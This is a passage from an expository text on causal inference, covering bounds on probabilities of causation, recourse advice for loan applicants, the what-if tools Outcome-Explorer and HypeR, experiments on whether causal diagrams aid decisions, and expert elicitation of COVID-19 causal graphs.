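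| Type of person | Fewest helped | Most helped |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds either way | 40% | 10% |
| Succeeds only with the action | 30% | 60% |
| Succeeds only without the action | 0% | 30% |
| Fails either way | 30% | 0% |

The share who succeed only because of the action can't be below 30%, because it has to account for the whole difference between 70% and 40%. It can't exceed 60%, because only 60% fail without the action. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, derive this in general. If p₁ is the success rate with the action and p₀ the rate without it,

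max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ share helped ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀).

These bounds are sharp, meaning that they can't be narrowed without further data or assumptions. If we assume that the action never makes anyone fail, the share is exactly 30%. For the treatment that S took, the bounds are 0% and 50%, and the two stories about S give these two extremes.

Records of what people choose for themselves can narrow the range. Suppose half of people take the action, and 90% of them succeed, compared with 70% of the others. Then 80% succeed overall, which is more than the 70% who succeed when everybody has to act. So at least 10% of people can succeed only without the action, and at least 40% succeed only with it. The full formula for combined data gives a range of 40% to 60%.

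Deja (2026), in *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation from combined experimental and observational data*, retells an example in which narrower bounds change a decision. A health authority is short of vaccine and wants to start with the group that has the larger share of people who would survive only if vaccinated. Trials put this share between 20% and 57% for older patients and between 10% and 55% for younger ones, so they don't settle which group should go first. Adding observational data can narrow the ranges to 20–40% for older patients and 40–55% for younger ones, which puts the younger patients first.

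For the drug that harmed most patients, the same reasoning limits how many it could have saved. Those who died without it make up 48.3% of all patients. Even if the whole 3.5% from the earlier calculation came from this group, the drug would have saved only 7% of them, so the bounds are 0% and 7%. The true figure in that example is about 2%. A doctor who withheld the drug could cite the upper bound in their defence without knowing any of the mechanisms.

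Courts face the reverse question when they ask whether an exposure caused an injury. If nothing confounds the comparison, at least 1 − p₀/p₁ of the exposed people who were injured would have escaped injury without the exposure. This lower bound exceeds one half when the exposure more than doubles the risk. Courts have often required such a doubling, which Tian and Pearl regard as a conservative reading of "more probable than not" because an exposure that raises the risk by less can still be more likely than not to have caused the injury.

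Mueller (2021), whose thesis is about narrowing bounds, says that they are often too loose to be informative, and that the assumptions needed for a single number are often too strong to defend. Comparing people with the same recorded features helps, but it soon leaves too few people in each group. Deja cites a simulation with 15 yes-or-no features and ten million cases, half experimental and half observational. Of the 32,768 possible combinations of features, only 529 appeared more than 1,300 times in both halves.

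### Advice without the true equations

The applicant can learn from bounds what is possible, but an adviser has to recommend something. Karimi and colleagues propose two methods, which both assume that the adviser knows the graph and that there are no hidden confounders.

Their first method keeps the question about the individual and averages over many plausible equations. It assumes that each feature is some function of its causes plus noise from a normal distribution. A Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over curves, represents the uncertainty about the function, with more weight on curves that fit the data. Each curve implies a different noise term for the applicant, and so a different result for the action. The method then looks for the cheapest action a for which

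average score after a ≥ 0.5 + γ × standard deviation of that score,

where 0.5 is the score needed for approval and γ sets the margin of safety. This deals with uncertainty about the shape of the curve. It doesn't deal with the reversal of thrift, because adding the noise in the same way at every salary rules that out from the start. Data can sometimes contradict this assumption, for example if savings vary more among high earners, but they can't confirm it.

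The second method instead estimates what would happen to people similar to the applicant. It keeps the features that the action does not affect and redraws the others from their distribution given their causes. A neural network learns this distribution from the data. Under both model A and model B, when X₁ is set to 0, X₃ is a random digit and the chance of approval is one half. The method makes no assumption about the form of the equations, but it ignores some of the recorded information about the applicant, such as the extra 2,500 in savings.

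The researchers test both methods on simulated loan applications with seven features, including education, income, savings and loan size. They wrote the equations themselves, inspired by a well-known German credit dataset, so they could check whether each recommendation led to approval. The table shows how often the recommendations worked in 100 runs for each type of lender's model, with the average effort, as a percentage of each feature's range, in brackets.

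| How the adviser predicts the effects | Linear model | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% (15.8) | 100% (11.0) | 100% (15.2) |
| Straight lines fitted to data | 19% (15.4) | 80% (11.0) | 94% (15.6) |
| Single curves fitted to data | 41% (15.6) | 87% (11.1) | 92% (15.1) |
| Gaussian processes | 100% (18.0) | 100% (11.7) | 100% (16.3) |
| Similar people | 94% (23.7) | 95% (12.0) | 100% (17.9) |

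With the linear model, advice from fitted straight lines required almost as much effort as the best possible advice and failed four times out of five. The action that takes the least effort lands on the threshold, so a small error in the equations can make it miss. Gaussian processes fixed this but required about 14% more effort. Some of the improvement probably comes from their margin of safety (γ was 2.5), which the fitted lines and curves lacked. An adviser using a single curve might have done nearly as well by aiming further above the threshold, but would have had to guess how far.

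Following advice based on similar people took 50% more effort than necessary with the linear model, and the advice still failed 6% of the time. Better data would not have helped much, because an action that works for a group on average can fail for one of its members. Even when the researchers used the true distributions, the success rate was 93%.

A smaller test with three features shows when the second method is worth its drawbacks. When the true noise was not simply added to the effect of the causes, single fitted curves succeeded in 70% of runs, Gaussian processes in 95% and the method based on similar people in 100%. With only 100 runs, the gap between the last two is small. These results show how the methods do in fairly well-behaved cases. They don't conflict with the proof that guarantees are impossible, because none of the simulations included a case like model B.

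### Dawid's objection

Some statisticians think the question about the individual is the wrong one to ask. In *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, Dawid (2000) argues that nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise or check the assumptions made about it, even though the conclusions may depend on those assumptions. He argues that counterfactual quantities are unnecessary for predicting the effects of an action and can mislead. A person deciding whether to take an aspirin for a headache needs to know how headaches usually go with aspirin and without it. How the two outcomes would be related within one person doesn't affect the choice.

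Models A and B support the factual part of this objection. Shpitser and Pearl reply that avoiding counterfactuals altogether goes too far, because we have to analyse them to find out which ones experiments can settle, and then to ask which assumptions would settle the rest. In a linear model, for example, every counterfactual can be answered from the data. This is a good reason to keep the notation, but someone still has to justify the assumption of linearity, and the reversal of thrift shows that a good fit is not enough to justify it.

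The dispute has continued in medicine. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) call it "dangerously misguided" to choose treatments by how patients would have fared under the alternative. Mueller and Pearl had given an example of a harmful treatment that, they said, only a counterfactual analysis would detect. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) replies that their comparison was uneven because only the counterfactual analysis used the data on what patients choose for themselves. It proves that, under Mueller and Pearl's own minimal assumptions, the two analyses always agree on whether there is harm once both use these data.

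For example, the bounds imply that the action with success rates of 70% and 40% harms at least 10% of people. But the calculation used for the drug also shows that those who choose not to act succeed 70% of the time, and would succeed only 50% of the time if they had to act. An adviser who knows this will not advise them to act, and does not need to work out how many people of each type there are.

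This defence of Dawid's view covers decisions about what to do next. A court deciding whether a treatment killed S needs to know what happened in a past case, and an average over future patients can't settle that. Data can at most give the court a range for the probability that the treatment killed S.

A refused applicant, by contrast, is looking ahead, so a question about similar people can come close to the question about the individual. An adviser could ask what happens over the following year to people who earn 75,000, have 25,000 in savings and then get a raise of 10,000. Their savings before the raise are another recorded feature, so a trial that gave some of them a raise and followed them up could answer the question. The trial would show whether thrifty people become extravagant on a higher salary. It would not show what this applicant would have saved by now on a different salary,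 but someone who wants a loan next year doesn't need to know that.

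## House prices and databases: two what-if tools built on causal graphs

A refused applicant depends on an adviser to do the causal calculations. Someone who has a causal graph could also build it into a tool that lets people ask their own what-if questions. Outcome-Explorer is for people without statistical training, and it shows the graph on screen with a dial for each variable. HypeR is for analysts, who type a question about a database, and the program uses the graph to work out the answer.

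### Setting the property tax

*Outcome-Explorer* (Hoque and Mueller, 2021) demonstrates its tool on the Boston house prices that Zhao and Hastie also used. An expert chooses a causal graph, and the tool then fits a linear equation for each variable that has causes in the graph. The tool uses these equations to make its predictions, so there is no separate predictive model to explain. To predict an area's median house price, the tool multiplies each direct cause of the price by a coefficient and adds up the results.

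In the housing graph, property tax depends on highway access and on how industrial the area is. Industry depends on highway access and distance from the city. If a user turns the highway dial and leaves industry and tax unset, the tool recalculates industry, then tax, then the price. Setting property tax to 300 is an intervention, do(tax = 300), which the tool shows by blurring the arrows into tax. The highway dial then still changes industry but no longer changes tax, so it can affect the price only along paths that don't go through tax. A higher tax still lowers the price in this graph. Clicking a cross beside the tax cancels the intervention and restores the arrows.

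When a user loads the record of a real area, the tool sets every variable to its recorded value. If the user cancels one of these settings, the tool replaces the recorded value with the value predicted from the variable's causes. For example, if an area has a tax of 300 but the equation predicts 350, cancelling the tax setting changes the tax to 350, even though the user hasn't asked about any change. The tool leaves out the abduction step, which would carry the difference of 50 over to the new situation. Its answers therefore describe an average area with the chosen settings, and may be wrong for the area the user loaded.

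Hoque and Mueller's imaginary user, Emily, wants to buy a house. She likes an area where the median price is about $35,000 (the data are from the 1970s) but has only $25,000, so she turns the tool's dials until the price comes down. She wants to know what areas at $25,000 are like, and she could learn that from ordinary records without cutting any arrows in the graph, since she is not going to change any area's property tax. A town council considering a change to its tax would have more use for the intervention.

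The dials also allow combinations that no real area has, so the tool includes a "realism meter". It sorts the known areas into clusters, models each cluster with a normal distribution, and calculates the probability that the user's area x belongs to cluster Cᵢ:

P(Cᵢ | x) = P(Cᵢ) × P(x | Cᵢ) / Σₖ P(Cₖ) × P(x | Cₖ).

The meter translates 0 as "Rare", 0.5 as "Moderately Common" and 1 as "Common".

This formula measures how much better x fits one cluster than the others, not how common x is. Suppose there are two equally large clusters, with taxes around 300 and 700 and a standard deviation of 50 in each. A tax of zero is six standard deviations from the nearer cluster, so hardly any area would have one. But it is 14 standard deviations from the other cluster, so the formula assigns it to the nearer one with a probability of almost 1, which the meter would call "Common". The formula's denominator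 would be a better guide, because it is small whenever x is far from every cluster.

### Eighteen people and a cheaper house

Hoque and Mueller compared the graph with SHAP, the program that divides a prediction among the features. They recruited 18 people aged 19 to 35 with no background in machine learning. Each person used two versions of Outcome-Explorer, one that showed only the graph and one that had two SHAP charts and boxes for typing in values. Both versions used the same causal model to make predictions. Each person used one version with the housing data and the other with diabetes data, in varying order. Like Emily, they had to reach a target prediction with as few and as small changes as possible.

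Some variables have no effect on the prediction once the user has set the variables between them and the outcome. People changed these irrelevant variables 5.68 times on average with SHAP and 3.00 times with the graph, a reduction of 47% (p < .02). The size of these changes fell by 36% (p < .001). People rated their understanding of the model higher with the graph (6.11 out of 7, compared with 4.34 with SHAP), but they did not trust it more.

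People using the graph were not significantly more efficient overall. They made 10.21 changes on average, compared with 12.74 with SHAP, and the time taken did not differ significantly either. Hoque and Mueller suggest that people with the graph spent the effort they saved on exploring the relevant variables. The averages give little support for this, because subtracting the irrelevant changes leaves about the same number for both, 7.21 with the graph and 7.06 with SHAP. The total fell by nearly as much as the irrelevant changes did, but it varied so much from person to person that a study of 18 people could easily miss a real difference.

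The reductions show that people notice which variables don't affect the prediction when the screen shows them. SHAP's charts also gave these variables an importance of zero, but some people kept changing them in case they affected other variables. That is a reasonable idea about house prices, but it was wrong for this model because those other variables were already fixed. One student said afterwards that they now understood house prices much better and would make an informed decision when buying a house. However, nobody checked whether the graph was right about Boston, so we can't tell from the study whether people learned anything true about house prices.

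*CausalXRL* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a program that learns to play a game. Participants with SHAP values could also step back through earlier moments of the game, while those with causal models could not, so any difference between the groups could come from this feature or from the type of explanation.

### Where the housing graph came from

In Hoque and Mueller's example, an imaginary engineer called Adam builds the housing graph. He runs the PC algorithm, which leaves the link between industry and distance from the city without a direction. Adam knows that distance can affect industry but the reverse is implausible, so he draws the arrow from distance to industry, and the measures of fit improve. He makes further edits in the same way. The final graph has a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.951 and a root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) of 0.0997, which Hoque and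 Mueller describe as a good fit.

Both measures start from the fact that a linear causal model implies a particular correlation between each pair of variables. The statistic χ² measures how far these are from the correlations in the data. If the model is right, χ² should be about as large as the degrees of freedom, df, which count the constraints that the model puts on the data. The two measures are

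CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀),

RMSEA = √((χ² − df) / (df × (n − 1))),

where n is the number of cases and the subscript 0 refers to a model in which all the variables are unrelated. A CFI of 0.951 means that Adam's graph removes about 95% of the excess misfit of that very poor model. By common rules of thumb, a CFI above 0.95 is good, while an RMSEA should be below about 0.06 and is poor above 0.10. Adam's graph only just passes on the first measure and is close to poor on the second. If he fitted it to all 506 areas, an RMSEA of 0.0997 implies that χ² was about six times as large as it should be for a correct model.

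Even a perfect fit would not establish the directions of the arrows. Suppose the correlation between highway access and industry is 0.6, and between industry and tax 0.7. A chain from highways to industry to tax implies a correlation of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 between highways and tax, and so do the two graphs that are Markov equivalent to it. Linear models built on these three graphs get the same CFI and RMSEA from any dataset. Only the graph in which industry is a collider implies a different correlation, zero. Poor fit can therefore reveal a wrongly placed collider or a missing arrow. But a graph that connects every pair of variables does not constrain the correlations, so it fits perfectly whichever way its arrows point.

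The improvement after Adam's edit is weak evidence for the direction he chose, because the algorithm's tests had allowed both directions and Hoque and Mueller do not report how well the reversed arrow would have fitted. Adam's stronger evidence is that building factories doesn't move a place further from the city.

Background knowledge is less decisive for other arrows. The graph has an arrow from property tax to house prices, but a town with cheap houses may need a higher tax rate to raise the same revenue. If that explains the correlation, the arrow should run from prices to tax. Cutting the tax would then not raise prices, but a user who turned down the tax dial would still see the price go up.

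Hoque and Mueller acknowledge that several graphs can satisfy an algorithm's constraints and recommend that people check the result. The three machine-learning researchers who tried the tool also wanted it to warn lay users that a causal relation might hold for one task but not in general. Xie, Du and Wu (2020) describe a similar tool for marketing analysts and student advisers in *A Visual Analytics Approach for Exploratory Causal Analysis*. They are less careful, and state that a learned graph equals the true graph if it implies the same distribution as the data. The message whispered between Ann, Ben and Cal is a counterexample to this claim.

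### Asking a database about laptop prices

An online shop might keep products and prices in one table and customer reviews in another. If an analyst raises the price of every Asus laptop by 10% and recalculates the average rating, it stays the same, because no formula in the database connects ratings to prices. *HypeR* (Galhotra, Gilad and colleagues, 2022) extends SQL, the standard language for querying databases, so that an analyst can ask how the ratings would change. Its what-if queries have up to five parts.

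| Part | In the laptop example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Products, each with its average rating and the average sentiment of its reviews | Builds one table from several |
| When | Brand = Asus | Selects the products to change |
| Update | Price = 1.1 × Pre(Price) | Makes the change |
| Output | Average of Post(Rating) | Specifies the result to report |
| For | Asus laptops with Post(Sentiment) > 0.5 | Selects the products to average over |

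"Pre" refers to a value before the change and "Post" to a value after it. Choosing between them in the last part of the query, which filters laptops by sentiment, can change the answer. Suppose two laptops have ratings of 4.5 and 3.5, for an average of 4.0, and both have sentiment above 0.5, so both count. The price rise lowers their ratings to 4.3 and 3.2 and pushes the second laptop's sentiment below 0.5. Because the query uses Post(Sentiment), only the first laptop still counts, and the average seems to rise to 4.3 although both ratings fell. Using Pre(Sentiment) instead would keep both laptops and give an average of 3.75.

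To predict the new ratings, HypeR looks in the causal graph for a set of columns C that meets the back-door condition for price and rating. If better laptops cost more and also get better ratings, for example, C has to account for quality. HypeR then uses the relation

P(rating after the update | old price = b, C = c) = P(rating | price = f(b), C = c),

where f is the change, here multiplication by 1.1. In other words, a laptop that used to cost $500 should now get the ratings that comparable laptops at $550 already get. HypeR estimates these from the data with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

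The graph can also include arrows between products. For example, a higher price for an Asus laptop may make a competing Vaio laptop look like better value. This kind of interference complicates experiments. HypeR uses the arrows to divide the database into blocks that do not affect one another, such as laptops, cameras and books, and works on each block separately.

An analyst can also use HypeR in reverse, to find out how to achieve a result. For example, if the analyst asks which price between $500 and $800 would maximise the average rating, HypeR searches the possible updates for the best one.

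### What HypeR's tests show

Galhotra and colleagues tested HypeR's answers on simulated data, where the correct answers can be calculated from the equations that generated the data. In one test, HypeR predicted how changes to a million bank customers' records would affect the share of customers with good credit. Its errors were below 5%. Account status and credit are strongly correlated, so a method that ignored the dependencies between columns wrongly predicted that improving customers' account status would give most of them good credit. HypeR also did well on simulated student data, where it correctly identified attendance as the best single thing to improve in order to raise grades.

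A version of HypeR without a graph was just as accurate. It assumes that every other column affects both the column that changes and the outcome, and adjusts for all of them. The tests therefore show that adjustment matters, but not that a graph is needed to choose what to adjust for. The graph did make queries faster, with an average time of 390 seconds on the million customers, compared with 1,173 without it.

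Galhotra and colleagues justify the default by pointing out that the full set of columns must contain the right ones. But it may also contain mediators or colliders that distort the answer, as income would for the lender's training course. The default's success on the simulated students is a little surprising, since attendance also affects how much they take part in class discussions.

On real data there is no known right answer to compare with, so Galhotra and colleagues ask whether the results seem reasonable. They find that about 32% of products would have an average rating above 4 if all prices were in the top fifth, and that lowering laptop prices raises this share to more than 60%. *Causal What-If and How-To Analysis Using HYPER*, a later demonstration by Shen, Heravi and colleagues (2023), reports an opposite result, in which raising Asus prices by 10% improves the ratings of the company's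 laptops and tablets and lowers those of its phones. The two queries differ, so both answers could be right. Either could easily pass as common sense, since cheap laptops are good value and expensive ones may seem better made.

From census records, HypeR estimates that 38% of people would earn more than $50,000 if everyone were married, compared with less than 9% if everyone were unmarried or divorced. Galhotra and colleagues mention that married people in these data report the income of their whole household. Marrying would then raise a person's recorded income by adding the spouse's pay, even if neither person earned more. No choice of back-door columns can fix this, because the outcome column measures household income for married people and individual income for others.

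More recent tools have similar gaps. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) builds interpretable models for what-if questions but tests them only with the correct graph, leaving the effect of a wrong graph to future work. *PRAXA* (2025) reviews 141 publications on what-if analysis and finds that most systems handle one step at a time, although people reason in several steps.

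### Do causal diagrams help people decide?

People may still make poor decisions with a correct graph. *How causal information affects decisions* (Zheng, Marsh and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments on this. In the first, 1,718 people advised Jane, a student who wants to avoid gaining weight in her first year at college. They could recommend a walk every weekend, a healthy diet, avoiding her friends or watching less television. Zheng and colleagues counted the healthy diet as correct. Some people saw only the question, some also saw a small causal diagram of what affects body weight, and some read the same information as text.

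The diagram made people less likely to choose it. In the second experiment, people answered a question about how a man with type 2 diabetes could keep his blood sugar under control when going out with friends, and this time the diagram helped those who did not have diabetes. The third experiment repeated both questions, and the fourth added new ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

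| Question | No information | Causal diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding weight gain | 88.8 | 80.1 |
| The same, repeated | 89.1 | 77.4 |
| Managing diabetes, people without it | 69.9 | 86.6 |
| The same, repeated | 66.9 | 86.6 |
| Reducing the risk in retirement savings | 70.3 | 58.0 (diagram or text) |
| Preventing diabetes, people without it | 68.9 | 74.7 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the last. Confidence moved in the same directions. The diagram reduced the share of people who felt very confident from 83% to 70% on the weight question and raised it from 42% to 69% on the question about managing diabetes.

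Zheng and colleagues conclude that diagrams help people in unfamiliar domains but hinder people who already have experience or beliefs about the subject. Their participants could read a diagram. When a made-up factory had one switch that sped up a conveyor belt and another that sped it up further, 92% of people with a diagram correctly turned on both. The evidence about personal experience is much weaker. In the second experiment, 8 of the 13 people with diabetes who saw no diagram answered correctly, compared with 5 of the 10 who saw one. In the fourth, all 7 who had no causal information answered correctly, compared with 5 of the 12 who had it. For retirement savings, people did worse with the information whether or not they had experience of investing.

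Some of the answers counted as wrong may have come from people who took the diagram seriously. In the weight experiment, the diagram raised the share of people who recommended walking from 9.1% to 14.5%, and the share who recommended avoiding friends from 0.9% to 4.4%. The diagram showed both exercise and social life as influences on weight, so some people may have concluded that several of the options would work. To prefer the diet, they needed to know how large each effect is, but an arrow shows only that an effect may exist.

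### Leaving things out

In a follow-up, *Less is more*, Kleinberg and Marsh (2023) tested whether the earlier diagrams contained too much information. They compared full diagrams of a subject with small ones that showed only the path leading to the best answer. Two of their six experiments used questions about weight, and the other four used twelve topics such as saving money, choosing a college and raising money for charity. In one experiment of each kind, instead of a small diagram, people saw the full diagram with the relevant path highlighted in orange. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the five experiments that assigned diagrams at random.

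| Experiment | No diagram | Relevant path | Path plus two variables | Full diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, 263 people | 68.3 | 84.1 | – | 68.1 |
| Weight, 253 people, path highlighted | 65.4 | 75.7 | – | 61.5 |
| Twelve topics, 300 people | 59.0 | 72.5 | – | 60.4 |
| Twelve topics, 300 people, path highlighted | 65.8 | 81.1 | – | 65.1 |
| Twelve topics, 400 people | 54.0 | 74.6 | 63.3 | 58.6 |

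The small diagrams helped every time, while the full ones made no significant difference. Highlighting clearly helped on the twelve topics, but on the weight questions its advantage over showing no diagram was not quite significant (p = .08). Adding two variables to a small diagram removed most of the benefit, even though the additions were meant to help people rule out a wrong answer. The highlighted diagrams contained as much information as the plain ones, so their success suggests that people struggle to find the part of a diagram that matters.

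This result is less encouraging than it looks for designers of what-if tools, because Kleinberg and Marsh had to know the best answer before they could draw the small diagram that pointed people towards it. Outcome-Explorer's designers can't know the best answer in advance, because they don't know which question a user will ask. A tool could perhaps highlight the paths from whichever variable the user is changing, but that wouldn't show whether changing the variable was a good idea.

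Small diagrams can also mislead. In one question, Daniel wants to lose weight and spends his weekends watching television and cooking. Without a diagram, 96% of people advised him to add vegetables to his recipes and 1% advised him to fast-forward through commercials. With a diagram of a single chain, from seeing food advertisements to diet to weight, 55% chose the vegetables and 44% chose the commercials. Kleinberg and Marsh did not count either answer as wrong, but skipping advertisements can help only if it changes what Daniel eats, so the diagram led many people to choose a less reliable way to improve his diet.

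### Why a correct diagram can get in the way

Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025), in *Causal information changes how we reason*, asked 337 people to explain their choices on four questions about weight, retirement savings and diabetes. People answered 61.6% of questions correctly without causal information, 53.5% with text and 50.1% with a diagram, replicating the earlier result. Without information, those who mentioned their prior knowledge, their experience or how easy an action would be tended to answer correctly. With a diagram, these no longer predicted a correct answer, and people who said they had relied only on the diagram did best. With text, people whose beliefs partly matched the information did worse. Kleinberg and colleagues suspect that it is hard to reconcile a diagram with beliefs that only partly agree with it. That is plausible, but the study did not assign beliefs at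 random, so other differences between people could explain the pattern.

Some of the "wrong" answers also reflected what people wanted. One participant chose exercise over medication because "we're overmedicating people". Others considered whether an action would make someone unhappy or be too hard to keep up. The diagrams left out these concerns, but a person who has to live with a decision has good reason to include them.

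Diagrams may work better for other tasks. Müller (2026), in *Treating symptoms or root causes*, cites an experiment in which diagrams helped both clinicians and novices choose more informative symptoms to look for when diagnosing a mental disorder. She also criticises the studies of everyday decisions for offering one sensible option among several implausible ones. People could answer by finding the matching box in the diagram, without understanding how anything worked.

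In her own experiment, people chose between ways of trimming a horse's hooves, most of which would help. Some removed the cause of a problem and others only its symptoms. Detailed diagrams of the mechanisms made people slightly less sceptical of treating the cause, but they still strongly preferred to treat the symptoms. In *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of text that could accompany a causal graph, plain explanations and stories, in an experiment on 240 people. They found the clearest difference on questions about which variables to adjust for when estimating a total effect.

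The preference for treating symptoms is sometimes reasonable. Müller points out that an action early in a causal chain can fail at more steps, and that its effect may weaken along the way. A diagram without numbers on its arrows can't show how serious these risks are.

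## Doctors drawing a causal model of COVID-19

Adam, the imaginary engineer who built the housing graph, had data to start from and could settle at least one arrow by common sense. Drawing a causal graph of COVID-19 in early 2020 was harder, because no large set of patient records was public and the early medical reports sometimes contradicted each other. In *Modeling COVID-19 disease processes by remote elicitation of causal Bayesian networks*, Mascaro, Wu and colleagues (2023) describe how they instead got their graphs from doctors through elicitation, a procedure for getting people to state which variables cause which.

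### How the sessions ran

Thirty-five medical experts, most of them in Australia, gave 126 hours of their time. Because Australia had so few cases, specialists there were free to talk, but many had little experience treating the disease. Their job was to interpret the literature using what they already knew about lungs, blood and infection. They worked with modellers, who knew about causal graphs, and coordinators, who knew some medicine and some modelling and could translate between the two groups.

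Most of the time went into seven group workshops on Zoom. Each lasted up to two hours and had between 7 and 12 experts. The modellers brought a draft graph based on the literature so that the experts had something to criticise. The group first agreed on the question the graph should answer. They then usually discussed one variable at a time, and the modeller asked what directly causes it and what it directly affects. When someone added a variable between two others, the modeller asked whether the old arrow between those two was still needed.

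The team had also tried sending out a 100-question survey before the early workshops, but stopped because the experts often felt that their answers depended on details the questions left out, which they could ask about in conversation. The team recorded the agreed meanings in a dictionary that defines each variable, explains how its direct causes affect it, and cites supporting research.

The experts mostly agreed, except about the immune system. One open question was how the virus reaches the air sacs deep in the lungs. Respiratory viruses usually infect the nose and throat first and then spread downwards. The experts thought this less likely for COVID-19 than direct infection of the lower airways or spread through the blood, but the data were limited, so the graph includes all three routes. This is the more cautious choice, because leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing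 one. Some patients have dangerously little oxygen but don't feel breathless. One proposed explanation was that the virus affects the nervous system, but the experts left this out as too speculative. The team took persistent disagreements to one-on-one meetings, and set its immune system model aside as too uncertain and probably more detailed than a prognosis requires.

### The graphs and how the team checked them

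The project produced two main graphs. The first begins with the virus entering the body and follows three connected pathways through the lungs (stiffening, poor gas exchange, and blood clots) to low blood oxygen and organ failure. The second follows severe cases through nine organ systems, with the most detail on the heart and blood vessels.

The modellers added rough probabilities to each graph and checked that it could reproduce typical courses of the disease. They also held 15 follow-up meetings. Eleven of these reviewed a graph from a workshop, and ten of those included someone who had not helped build it. Finally, they sent the graphs to all participants for approval.

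This procedure can catch a mistake that another specialist would notice, but not one that specialists share. The new reviewers also saw a finished graph, which may have influenced them. Having them draw their own graphs first and then comparing the results would have been a harder test.

Mascaro and colleagues did not test the two graphs against patient data. They later used the second graph to design a simpler model for hospital patients, which predicted about as well as standard methods such as logistic regression. This result is encouraging for prognosis but is weak evidence that the arrows point the right way, since a Markov equivalent graph with some arrows reversed could predict just as well.

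### Five ways of asking

The workshops combined drawing a graph with listing causes. The table compares these two methods with three others. Its comments on drawing, free speech and numerical questions are based on *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026), a review of research on people's causal beliefs.

| Method | What people do | Advantage | Problem |
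|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing a graph | Draw arrows between variables | Fast, and gives a complete graph | They may not realise that a missing arrow rules out an influence |
| Judging pairs | State which of two variables affects the other, if either | Nobody can overlook a pair | 30 variables make 435 pairs |
| Listing causes | Name the direct causes of each variable | Far fewer questions | Causes are easy to forget |
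| Free speech | Explain in their own words, which researchers turn into a graph | Close to how people normally talk about causes | The words may fit several graphs |
| Numerical questions | Estimate probabilities under each intervention | Does not assume that beliefs form a graph | Too many questions, which may also suggest new links |

It can be hard to turn what people say in their own words into a reliable causal graph. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a study in which people explained, in their own words, what had caused a rise in inflation. Two research assistants then turned each answer into a graph. If one assistant drew a particular link, the other drew it 77% of the time, but they produced exactly the same graph for only 51% of answers. When one assistant's graph included an indirect effect, the other's matched it only 21% of the time. Free-form answers may be good enough for finding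 out which causes people have in mind, but not how they think those causes are connected.

There is little evidence about which method best predicts behaviour. In an experiment by Ambuehl and Huang, people spent 100 rounds interacting with a system of three yes-or-no variables. They then estimated the probabilities of these variables under every intervention, and also drew a graph. Their estimates predicted their choices well, but their graphs predicted neither their choices nor their estimates.

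The doctors' graphs may still represent what they believe. A modeller was there to ask what each arrow meant, and the doctors had much more experience with the human body than 100 rounds could give. Asking them for numbers on every effect would have been impractical for COVID-19. Even with only ten yes-or-no variables, setting each one to either value and asking about the other nine takes 10 × 2 × 9 = 180 estimates. But the experiment is a good reason not to trust arrows that people draw on a blank sheet without checking them. A researcher could ask for numbers on the few effects that matter most and check that they fit the drawing.

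### Where elicited graphs go wrong

The most damaging fault is probably a missing common cause. Both COVID-19 graphs leave out background factors such as age and vaccination, because the experts could not say which variables each factor affects directly. Mascaro and colleagues argue that the graphs are valid without these factors and that other researchers can add them later. Leaving them out seems fine for describing how the disease develops, but they also recommend the graphs for finding confounders, and age is an obvious one. Someone who used the published graph to estimate the effect of low blood oxygen on organ failure would not find age among the variables to adjust for.

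People also mix up direct and indirect effects. Ambuehl and colleagues report that people who learn about a chain from X to Y to Z often add an arrow from X straight to Z. The wording of the question can produce the same mistake. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd*, use a small textbook model of lung disease in which smoking causes breathlessness only by causing other diseases. The right answer is no if we ask whether smoking *directly* affects breathlessness, but yes if we ask whether it is *upstream* of breathlessness, so a researcher who draws an arrow for every yes will add a false one from smoking to breathlessness. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) assumes that real experts tend to answer the upstream question. When its simulated experts knew about direct links instead, the resulting graphs contained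 fewer false arrows and just as many true ones.

A causal graph can't contain loops, but causes and effects in the body can form them. For example, damaged lungs fail to remove carbon dioxide, which makes the blood acidic, and this acidosis can damage the lungs further. When experts described a relationship that ran both ways, the modellers drew only one arrow, choosing the influence that came first, acted faster or was stronger, and made a note of the other. The team's later model for hospital patients instead gives each variable a separate copy for each point in time. Lung damage on Monday can then cause acidosis on Tuesday, which causes more lung damage on Wednesday, without creating a loop in the graph.

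Finally, variables can be vague or overlap. The team replaced "electrolyte imbalance" with the more specific "acidosis", but kept "V/Q mismatch" and "shunt", which overlap. In a V/Q mismatch, parts of the lung get air and blood in the wrong proportions. A shunt is the extreme case, in which blood passes through a part that gets no air. Since a shunt is a mismatch by definition, nobody could create a shunt and leave the mismatch unchanged, so an arrow between the two doesn't describe a cause. The team kept both because the experts consistently distinguished them and would treat them differently, one with air pressure and the other with extra oxygen.

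### Starting from published studies

A group of experts may forget a variable that earlier studies measured. Ferguson, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence synthesis for constructing directed acyclic graphs (ESC-DAGs)*, propose building the graph from such studies in a fixed sequence:

1. **Mapping.** Turn each study into a graph. Draw every control variable as a confounder, and connect all the variables to each other.
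2. **Translation.** Check each arrow and its reverse. Could the cause have come first? Is the effect plausible? Does a theory support it? Would the outcome differ if everyone had one value of the cause rather than another? Delete or reverse the arrows that fail, but not merely because no theory supports them, and record the reasons in a log.
3. **Integration.** Combine the surviving arrows from all the studies into one graph, and merge variables that measure nearly the same thing.

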